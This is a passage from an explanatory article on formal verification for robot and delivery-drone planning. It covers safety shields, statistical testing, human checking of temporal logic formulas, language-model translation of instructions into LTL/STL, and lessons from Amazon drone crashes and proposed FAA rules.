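The shield enforces a maximum probability of violation by giving the drone a risk budget. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and each exposed leg has a worst-case risk of 0.02. After the drone completes one exposed leg without a violation, the remaining budget v satisfies 0.02 + 0.98v = 0.05, so v is about 0.031. After a second, it is about 0.011. This is less than the risk of a third exposed leg, so the shield blocks that leg but still allows the drone to wait somewhere safe.

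If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield meets the required probability, both during and after training. A second theorem bounds how much the shield reduces reward, and this reduction shrinks as more samples narrow the intervals.

The example of the two towns applies here too, because G ¬nofly₁ has no deadline. Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the method requires either a list of which transitions exist or a minimum probability for those that do. If the minimum is 0.01, 368 identical outcomes are enough to rule out any other outcome with 95 percent confidence, provided this is the only confidence interval computed. If the minimum is 0.001, 3,688 are needed.

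The experiments used two versions each of three simulated environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and the game *Pacman*. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever the method could build them. With too few samples in a slippery version of *Pacman*, the intervals were so wide that no shield met the requirement. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

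Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, so it could reveal large violations but not small ones. All the environments had a single agent. The samples came from a simulator, where entering a no-fly zone does no harm. Collecting them in real flight would require trying dangerous actions before the shield exists.

### Testing a finished policy

Testing one fixed policy is much easier than finding the best one. The earlier calculation for 300 test flights applies to any number of trials, so 3,000 independent missions without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 per mission. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of drones or the size of the joint state, so testing ten drones takes no more missions than testing one.

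A single failure raises the required number of missions to about 4,740. The operator has to choose the number in advance, because a test that continues until the result looks good gives less confidence than stated. If the team retrains its policy after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

The test also needs a result from every mission, so it must be possible to tell whether the formula is satisfied by the time the mission ends. For a patrol, the operator again needs structural knowledge. Perez and colleagues show that if the recurrence time T is known, it is enough to run the policy for T steps and check whether the loop it has entered satisfies the formula. With ε = 0.05, 600 runs estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence.

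### Failures too rare to wait for

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the team would need about 3 million missions without a failure. At 15 minutes each, that is more than 85 years of flying. Simulation is faster, but estimating a probability of one in a million with a typical error of 10 percent takes about 100 million ordinary simulated missions.

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each failure a correspondingly smaller weight. Suppose a mission fails exactly when a normally distributed gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a million missions. If the simulator instead draws gusts from a distribution centred on that threshold, half the missions fail. After weighting, about 540 missions give the same accuracy as the 100 million.

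The new distribution may miss some kinds of failure. If equally strong gusts from the opposite side also cause failures, the estimate will look precise but be only half the true probability, because the shifted simulator will almost never produce those gusts. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, warn that a badly chosen distribution can be worse than ordinary simulation.

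They avoid choosing one. Their method uses a Markov chain, a random walk in which each sample modifies the last, to generate disturbances that make a finished system violate its STL formula. It estimates the probability of failure from these samples. An engineer can also see from the samples how the system fails, and for linear systems with normally distributed noise, the method can adjust the controller to make failure less likely.

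Scher and colleagues require the formula to have finite time limits and the distribution of the disturbances to be known. Knowing the distribution is the harder requirement, because a one-in-a-million failure usually depends on its extreme end, where there are almost no measurements. If the threshold stays the same but the gusts vary 10 percent more than the model assumes, the failure probability in the example rises from about 1 to about 8 in a million.

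### What each approach has to assume

The theorem concerns learning algorithms that are not given the transition probabilities, plan for a formula with no fixed deadline, and are claimed to be nearly optimal. The five approaches differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| Approach | What must be known or assumed | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Every outcome that can occur | No, because it doesn't use probabilities |
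| Highest satisfaction probability | The transition probabilities, or ranges that contain them | Only if they come from trials |
| Learning from reward | Nothing to start learning; for a guarantee, a deadline or structural knowledge | Yes |
| Checking actions at run time | Every outcome or motion that matters for safety | Not if the model is given; a shield learned from samples faces the same obstacle |
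| Error bounds from recordings | Past and future errors are exchangeable | No, because it doesn't claim to find the best policy |

Conformal prediction is unaffected, even though it learns its margins entirely from data. It covers a fixed number of future steps and allows a stated probability of failure. If a cyclist has a 0.001 probability of doing something that never appears in the recordings, that risk fits within an allowed failure probability of 0.05. At the gate, conformal prediction would give no reason to prefer either passage.

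The theorem doesn't apply to worst-case planning and shields with a given model, because someone has already listed the possible outcomes. Trials can add to this list but can't show that it is complete. After 3,000 uneventful flights between the depot and the charger, there could well still be a 0.0005 probability of a gust on each flight.

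## Whether the formula says what people meant

Suppose an operator writes, "Both drones must visit the charger." One designer translates this as F charger₁ ∧ F charger₂ and another as F (charger₁ ∧ charger₂). The second formula requires the drones to be at the charger at the same moment, perhaps because a technician will change both batteries in one stop. This trace separates the two formulas:

| Step | Drone 1 | Drone 2 |
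|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depot | Depot |
| 1 | Charger | Depot |
| 2 | Depot | Charger |
| 3 and later | Depot | Depot |

This flight satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Every trace that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, because drones that are at the charger together have both visited it. A planner given the first formula may well return this flight, along with a proof that it is correct. If the operator wanted a joint visit, a person has to notice that the formula doesn't match that intention, because no further computation on the formula will reveal the mistake.

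### The claim that formulas are readable

Many researchers consider temporal logic well suited to this check. Every symbol in a formula has a stated meaning, unlike the weights of a neural network, and anyone who knows the symbols can turn the formula into a sentence. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can use such formulas. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

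Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, on 30 cases each. Each case showed the starting positions in a game of capture the flag and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's moves. Blue wins by taking a flag home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins, some such plan loses, or no plan satisfies the formula. The formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols and appeared as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees.

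On average, participants got 45 percent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the formulas were valid, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reader with the same habit would approve F (pharmacy₁ ∧ F clinic₁) after imagining a normal delivery and miss that it also permits an empty-handed trip.

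Participants preferred the English format to the raw formulas, but their answers were not significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main problem. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Asking people to draw examples

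Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve these judgments with active learning, a teaching method in which people work through examples themselves. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas in a similar game, but with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. One group only answered. Before answering, a second group had to draw routes that satisfied the formula, either three that won the game to call the formula valid or one that lost to call it invalid. A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the formula.

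| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the groups did not differ significantly. Excluding people who had given up left only 13 to 15 members in each group, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, or one that takes more than a single session to appear.

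The routes may explain why drawing them helped so little. Without feedback, 34 percent of them violated the formula. When a formula allowed a loss, though, the participants who wrongly approved it had more often drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to find three winning routes, but that doesn't prove that every route satisfying the formula wins. One participant described a better strategy of imagining a "suicidal" robot that wanted to be caught. Worst-case planning similarly assumes that the wind will push the robot toward failure.

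### How far this applies to professionals

Both experiments recruited mostly from the general public and used a game that was new to everyone. An engineer who has worked with the same drones for years knows how they usually fail, and has more to lose from a wrong answer than a small payment. For reasons like these, Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures to real-world validation. They also point out that experts in formal methods rarely check formulas by hand, so the test measured a skill that the experts' training doesn't emphasise.

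Professionals also have tools that the participants lacked. An engineer could write "blue wins" as a second formula and have a model checker search for a plan that satisfies the first formula but not the second. This check would have answered every question in both experiments, but only because winning is easy to define. Hurley and colleagues chose a simple goal so that each question would have an objective answer, and they acknowledge that real intentions are harder to define. If the operator wants the drones to "complete the task safely", someone has to write the second formula too, and could misunderstand the operator in the same way.

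The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a formula with a precise meaning can still be hard to check, but they don't measure how many errors a trained team with a model checker would miss.

### Judging traces instead of formulas

Since people have trouble reading formulas, another option is to ask them about examples. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, which Prasad, Austen and colleagues published at the programming conference ECOOP in 2026, presents a tool called PICK that does this:

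1. The user describes a requirement in English, and a language model writes several candidate formulas, typically about four.
2. The tool groups candidates that have the same meaning and computes traces on which the remaining ones disagree.
3. The user accepts or rejects each trace.
4. An accepted trace counts for every candidate that it satisfies and against every other one. A rejected trace counts against every candidate that it satisfies. Two counts against a candidate normally eliminate it.
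5. The process ends when one candidate with enough support is left, or none.

For the charger instruction, PICK could show the trace with separate visits and another with a joint visit. An operator who wants a joint visit would reject the first trace without having to know where the brackets belong. If the operator's answers rule out every candidate formula, the operator learns before take-off that either the language model never wrote the right formula or the answers contradict each other.

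In the LTL experiment, 50 online participants with programming experience, but no assumed knowledge of LTL, worked on three requirements for a panel of coloured lights. One requirement was that the red light is on in exactly one state. The candidate formulas came from two earlier studies, in which people trained in LTL had written them for the same requirements. The novices reached the right formula in 56 percent of cases, compared with 43 and 44 percent for the trained people.

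This comparison somewhat favours the novices, because their list always contained a correct formula, while the trained people had to write one themselves. The novices' advantage was significant for only one requirement, that the light is on exactly once.

Prasad and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments with control groups, which covered access rules and regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. In one regular-expression problem, 22 percent of the control group, who chose from a plain list, chose correctly, compared with 60 to 72 percent of those who judged examples. In another, where none of the candidates was correct, 26 percent of the control group noticed, compared with 66 to 70 percent of those who judged examples. Gains on other problems were smaller, and some were not significant.

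A team of drones would be a harder test, because a trace for ten drones lists ten positions at every step, while each state on the panel consisted of only three lights. The method also requires a program that can decide whether two formulas have the same meaning. Such programs exist for LTL, but the problem is undecidable in general for STL.

### Building a formula piece by piece

PICK leaves open how reliable the language model's candidates are. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, translate an English instruction into a single LTL formula and bound the probability that it is wrong. Their method adds one piece at a time, either an operator or a proposition:

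1. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives the instruction, the robot's skills and the formula so far. It proposes the next piece ten times.
2. A program discards invalid proposals, merges synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle", and computes each piece's share of the remaining proposals.
3. The program keeps every piece whose share reaches a threshold. If only one piece is left, it joins the formula.
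4. If several are left, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same steps, and the program keeps only the pieces that both models support.
5. If there are still several, the user chooses one. If the right piece is missing, the user stops the translation.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the formula so far is "F (". If the first model proposes pharmacy₁ nine times and clinic₁ once, the program adds pharmacy₁. If the split is six to four, it consults the second model.

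The program uses conformal prediction to set the threshold. For each of 200 instructions with known formulas, it records the lowest share that either model gave to a correct piece at any step. It then chooses a threshold that nearly all of these values meet or exceed. For a new instruction of the same kind, the correct piece stays available at every step with the chosen probability.

The table shows results for one robot's delivery tasks, which were of the same kind as the calibration instructions, and for unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages or answering questions.

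| Target | Delivery tasks: correct | Delivery tasks: formulas that needed a user's help | Unfamiliar tasks: correct | Unfamiliar tasks: formulas that needed a user's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

Without the second model, 30 to 36.5 percent of the delivery formulas needed a user's help. When the first model worked alone and always took its most frequent answer, 87.4 percent of its formulas were correct.

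On delivery tasks, the method met its 99 percent accuracy target, with an error rate below 1 percent. The results on unfamiliar tasks are more worrying, because the error rate rose to 15.5 percent while the share of formulas that needed help rose only from 4 to 6 percent. An operator who sees few questions therefore can't conclude that the translations are reliable.

The guarantee also depends on the user picking the correct piece whenever it is offered. That piece may be "always" or "until", so the user needs some of the skill that the capture-the-flag participants lacked. Showing a trace for each option, as PICK does, might make the choice easier.

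The experiment counts a formula as correct only if it is equivalent to the one in the data set. One instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4, "while" making a delivery. The data set's formula lets the delivery begin before the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that the instruction can also mean that the whole delivery happens after the robot reaches street 4. That reading gives a different formula, which the experiment counts as wrong. An operator who meant the second reading could therefore get the wrong formula despite the 99 percent success rate.

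### Withholding doubtful translations

A system can leave the translator unchanged and decide when to trust its output. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a system. A filter first withholds instructions that look unlike the calibration data. One language model then turns the translated formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also repeats the translation five times and checks how many of the formulas are equivalent. It combines the two checks into a score and withholds the formula if the score is too poor.

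The guarantee limits wrongly accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, not of accepted formulas. On an STL benchmark, the system accepted 34.7 percent of translations at a 10 percent limit, so up to 10/34.7, or about 29 percent, of the accepted formulas could be wrong. This is still better than using every translation, since the translator, GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt, was wrong 48 percent of the time. On an LTL benchmark, the translator was wrong 50 to 65 percent of the time, and the system accepted nothing at the 10 percent limit.

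These error rates probably overstate GPT-5.2's difficulty with temporal logic. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for this kind of translation, had an error rate of only about 2 percent, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's mistakes concern the benchmark's conventions. One instruction is that if one fact holds then another does, "and this scenario has to always hold" for time units 3 to 12. GPT-5.2 applied the interval to the whole rule, while the benchmark applies it only to the second fact, and either reading is defensible. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting formulas.

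Repeating a translation reveals where a model's output varies, but not a misreading that recurs every time. Among the STL translations that came out the same each time, 37.5 percent were still wrong. If a model always translates the instruction as letting the two drones visit the charger separately, all five formulas will match. The English version, "each drone visits the charger at some point", will also look like a fair paraphrase of the instruction. Only asking the operator would then reveal the mistake.

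### Letting the language model choose the actions

The operator could also do without a formula. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner in which a language model chooses each robot's actions from the mission in English. The robots take turns, and each choice takes the earlier ones into account. The model scores every action available to the robot, and a conformal threshold determines which remain. If several remain, the team can retry the step in a different order, and after a set number of attempts a person decides. Because the robots take turns, the model scores 50 actions per step for ten drones with five actions each, instead of millions of joint actions.

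The error bound covers the whole plan, so with the chosen probability every action in it is right, provided that new missions resemble the calibration missions and people answer requests for help correctly. The mission succeeds if the robots also carry out every action without error. That last condition assumes there are no gusts in the corridor, which most of the other approaches were designed to handle.

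A direct planner also produces no formula that a model checker or a shield could test the plan against. With a target of 95 percent, up to 5 percent of missions may contain a wrong action, which could send both drones into the corridor. Translation carries a similar risk, but only when someone creates the formula. The operator can examine that formula, try it on traces and reuse it for every later flight, whereas with a direct planner the risk recurs on each new mission.

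Accuracy alone doesn't favour either approach. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that a direct planner called CMAS produced a correct plan for 88 percent of 182 single-robot tasks, compared with 87.4 percent for translation without any help.

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents HERACLEs, a planner for a single robot that combines the two approaches. Each mission is a short LTL formula whose propositions are subtasks in plain English, such as "deliver the apple to location A". An LTL planner works out the order of the subtasks, and a language model plans the actions for each one. With GPT-3.5 and no requests for help, HERACLEs solved 93 percent of missions with four to six subtasks, while SayCan, a planner that received the whole mission in English, solved 14 percent. Both solved 96 percent of missions with one subtask,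 so the advantage came from splitting up the mission.

The split also reduced the need for help. With the small model Llama 3-8B and a target of 95 percent, HERACLEs had a help rate of 24 percent, compared with 71 percent for KnowNo, an earlier conformal planner without a formula. The split may matter less with newer language models. CMAS with GPT-3.5 solved none of the missions with four to six subtasks, whereas it reached 88 percent in the later test, though the tasks were different.

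For the drones, such a formula could be F deliver ∧ (¬photograph U deliver), where "deliver" stands for "take the medicine from the pharmacy to the clinic". This is much easier to check than one that lists every region. But what counts as a delivery now depends on the language model, for example whether the drone may leave the medicine on the landing pad or must wait for someone to collect it.

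## How far the results carry over to real robots and delivery drones

A proof about a formula covers only the model, even when the formula means what the operator intended. Most tests of these methods run in simulation, and the hardware trials are small and short.

### Trials on hardware

Among these trials, the inspection of a tower comes closest to commercial work. Silano, Baca and colleagues (2021), in *Power Line Inspection Tasks with Multi-Aerial Robot Systems via Signal Temporal Logic*, planned flights for two drones that had to film four places around a tower 20 m high. With times in seconds, and without the clauses about obstacles and the edge of the workspace, the mission was roughly

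G≤60 (separation ≥ 3 m) ∧ F≤40 a₁ ∧ F≤40 b₁ ∧ F≤40 c₂ ∧ F≤40 d₂ ∧ F[40,60] (home₁ ∧ home₂),

where a, b, c and d are the places to film. Planning with a smooth version of robustness took 21 seconds, and 43 seconds for four drones and eight places. The onboard computers received the finished trajectories before take-off. Silano and colleagues report that real flights with a DJI F450, a small four-rotor drone, satisfied the specification and the limits on speed and acceleration. They don't give the number of flights, their duration or any failures. Two of their other results come only from simulation: four drones finished in 60 seconds an inspection that took one drone 255, and a replanner corrected large disturbances. *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems* (2024) applies STL to wind turbines and also involved field experiments.

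The last-mile delivery test by Thompson and colleagues used two ground robots in an area of 6.3 by 10.6 m. One played a slow truck with four packages, and the other a fast delivery vehicle that could carry one package at a time. The formula required a visit to each of four addresses within 35 steps of 1.5 seconds each. The model represented the rest of the task with a package counter that rose when the robots met, fell at an address and had to stay between 0 and 1. Planning took 82.4 seconds, longer than the 52.5-second mission. The robots completed the deliveries, but the paper describes only one run.

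In *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), one drone flew for 192 seconds in a 4 by 8 m room and satisfied six STL formulas at once, including a requirement to avoid a danger zone between seconds 55 and 75. It also recovered from a physical disturbance late in the flight. A single successful flight rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

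Thompson and colleagues' robots got their positions from motion-capture cameras, as did the four drones used to test UMBRELLA. These cameras are far more precise than satellite navigation, so the trials leave out much of the uncertainty that a delivery drone faces outdoors.

### Wrong labels

On a real drone, the labels come from sensors. In December 2024, Amazon was testing MK30 delivery drones in Pendleton, Oregon, when one cut power to its six propellers 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, caused the software to register a landing and shut off the propellers.

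A designer could write the intended rule as G (motors off → landed). Both flights satisfied this rule according to the drones' own data, so a shield using that data would have allowed the shutdown.

Earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, but Amazon had removed them, as Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* recounts. With the switches, the rule could be

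G (motors off → (lidar shows ground ∧ switch pressed)).

A shield could have enforced this rule and kept both drones in the air, as long as the switches worked. With the shield, though, a jammed switch would leave the propellers running after a real landing.

Amazon was testing the same software upgrade on both drones, so their risks were linked, much as when one storm front hits two drones.

Accounts of the trigger differ. Claims Journal describes an update that made rain more likely to confuse the lidar, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* quotes the official probable cause, an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

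### Between the plan and the motors

A model with coarse time steps can miss a collision. Thompson and colleagues' robots had to stay at least 0.4 m apart, but the constraint applied only at the planned steps, 1.5 seconds apart. At top speeds of 1.0 and 0.2 m/s, the robots can change their relative position by 1.8 m between steps, while the circle each robot must keep clear of the other is 0.8 m wide. The robots could therefore collide between two consecutive steps even if the plan satisfies the constraint at both.

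Shorter steps reduce this risk but make the problem larger. Thompson and colleagues' program had 480 binary variables, and with the same number per step, 0.3-second steps would require about 2,400. Silano and colleagues could use 0.05-second steps because their smooth method needs no binary variables.

The robots may also fail to follow the plan. Tumova and colleagues describe a test on a platform that imitates weightless motion in two dimensions, where robots moved a free-floating object by bumping into it. The object had to visit three regions and a goal, in any order. The offline plan used a simple model of impacts and left out disturbances, so the robots had to replan during the run to satisfy the formula. A plan with little slack leaves less room for such errors. When Silano and colleagues also minimised energy use, the simulated drones flew closer to the obstacles and robustness fell.

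Delays also matter. In the road-network experiment by Ulusoy and colleagues, uploads fell far behind the plan when the robots didn't wait for each other.

Designers must decide what a drone should do when communication fails. Suppose drone 2 is waiting for a signal that the corridor is clear, and the radio fails. Drone 2 stays safe but never delivers if it keeps waiting, and it may hit drone 1 if it enters without the signal.

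### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was injured. The times below come from the investigators' factual records, which the website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | A ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
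| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so the map was correct at 06:58 and wrong an hour later. A stricter rule could require a scan in the 60 minutes before every take-off. Some versions of temporal logic have operators for the past, such as O≤60 φ ("once"), which holds if φ was true at some moment in the last 60 minutes. The rule is then

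G (takeoff → O≤60 scan).

The first drone departed 169 minutes after the scan. A shield could have held it on the ground just by comparing the current time with the time of the last scan, and a new scan would probably have revealed the crane. But the rule limits only the age of the map. A drone that took off at 07:50, while workers were still raising the crane, would have satisfied the rule because the scan was 52 minutes old.

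Another rule could have protected the second drone:

G (lost₁ → (¬enter₂ W cleared)).

Here lost₁ means the operator has lost contact with the first drone, enter₂ means the second drone enters the same route, and "cleared" means someone has checked the route. W is "weak until", which works like U but also holds if the route is never cleared and the second drone never enters it. The first drone's recording ends at 09:49:03, and the second drone departed more than seven minutes later, according to its own record on NTSB Reports. That was enough time for a shield to stop the second drone, if the shield had received a report of the loss and data showing that the routes overlapped. The records don't include when the operator noticed the loss.

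A barrier function could have protected even the first drone without a new scan, but only if onboard sensors had detected the crane in time. The crane stood about 2 km from the departure point, and the drone reached it in 99 seconds, so it averaged at least 20 m/s. If the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and takes one second to recognise an obstacle, it must detect the boom from at least 60 m away to stop in time.

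Cables are harder to detect than cranes. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone that had just made a delivery near Detroit struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed, lost a propeller and came down on a roof (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*). Another Amazon drone had earlier clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, according to FLYING. A designer can easily write the rule "never touch a cable", but no approach can enforce it without a map or a sensor that shows the cables.

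A worst-case plan that assumed no obstacle appears between scans would have lost its guarantee when the crane appeared. A planner that maximises the probability of success would have needed data on how often cranes appear along the route. It would also have had to treat the two flights as linked, because one crane endangers every drone that follows the same path.

Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and said they would resume the day after, following an internal review.

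### Rules for flying out of sight

Amazon needs special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly its delivery drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024) for Tolleson lists two permissions, an exemption under Section 44807 of US transport law and a Part 135 certificate, which charter airlines also hold. The service is growing under such permissions, and *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (Gunn, August 2026) reported plans to expand it to nearly 500 US cities.

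The proposed Part 108 rules would create a general framework for routine flights of this kind. The final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The proposal would also change who gives way. Under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to a Part 108 drone. Exceptions cover aircraft that are using an airport or heliport, flying in Class B or C airspace (around busier airports), or flying over the most densely populated areas. In simplified form, the rule is

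G ((conflict ∧ ¬broadcast ∧ ¬airport ∧ ¬classBC ∧ ¬dense) → aircraft yields),

where "conflict" means that the two are on course to come too close.

This formula restricts a pilot whom the drone's operator doesn't control, so the drone's planner treats it as an assumption about the environment, like GF calm in the corridor. If the pilot never sees the drone, the assumption can fail, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The drone can't solve this by listening for broadcasts, because the rule concerns aircraft that don't send any.

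Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The pilots' association AOPA objected to the proposal, citing the crane collisions. According to FLYING, AOPA argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes point to a systemic problem.

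Drones from different companies can also avoid each other by coordinating before take-off. The industry standard ASTM F3548 describes how operators' software exchanges planned flight volumes, each with a start and end time, so that operators can change plans that overlap. This exchange resembles the corridor rule, G ¬(corridor₁ ∧ corridor₂), but it keeps the plans apart, so a drone that strays from its planned volume can still meet another drone.

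Neither the crane records nor Ryan's account of Part 108 provides evidence that temporal logic or formal proof is used to approve these drones or keep them apart. Operators may use such methods without publishing them.

### Scoring recorded runs

Formulas can also measure how well a run went after it ends. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) present a tool that connects STL formulas to nine robot simulators and benchmarks. It computes robustness during a run or from a saved run. They used it on learned robot-arm policies, which researchers usually compare by success rate.

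In one task, an arm had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. Two placements looked nearly the same, but one passed by 0.056 mm and the other failed by 14.9 mm. In another task, the arm had to put two mugs on two plates. One policy succeeded in all 50 runs and another in 45. In the five failures, both mugs were resting on their plates and the result was within 4 mm of the success threshold, so the gap between the policies came from where that threshold was set.

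The benchmark can also count a run as a success when the goal holds only briefly. Another policy had succeeded in 47 runs of the mug task. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit let these runs continue for one second, the goal held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one run, the benchmark counted a success while the gripper was still holding a mug, and the gripper then lifted the mug off the plate again.

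Formulas can also test requirements that the success rate does not measure. In a task where the arm had to switch on a stove, one policy exceeded a contact-force limit of 140 newtons in 42 of its 49 successful runs, and another did so in 47 of 50. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then tried a formula that allows brief peaks, requiring the force to stay below 280 newtons and to fall back below 140 within half a second whenever it exceeds that limit. The first policy violated this formula in only 15 of its successful runs, and the second in 12.

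SPECOLA uses the exact state of a simulated world. Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave physical robots, whose sensor readings arrive late and contain errors, to future work. Other tools, such as RTAMT and Breach, compute robustness from recorded signals and could score a drone's flight log, but any error in the log would affect the score. The first Tolleson drone's data put it about 200 feet above the ground just before the collision, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197.3 feet. With these figures, the requirement "fly above the crane" would count as satisfied, with a robustness of plus 2.7 feet, even though the drone hit the crane. The crane operator estimated that the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet, at least 35 feet lower than the drone's data indicated.
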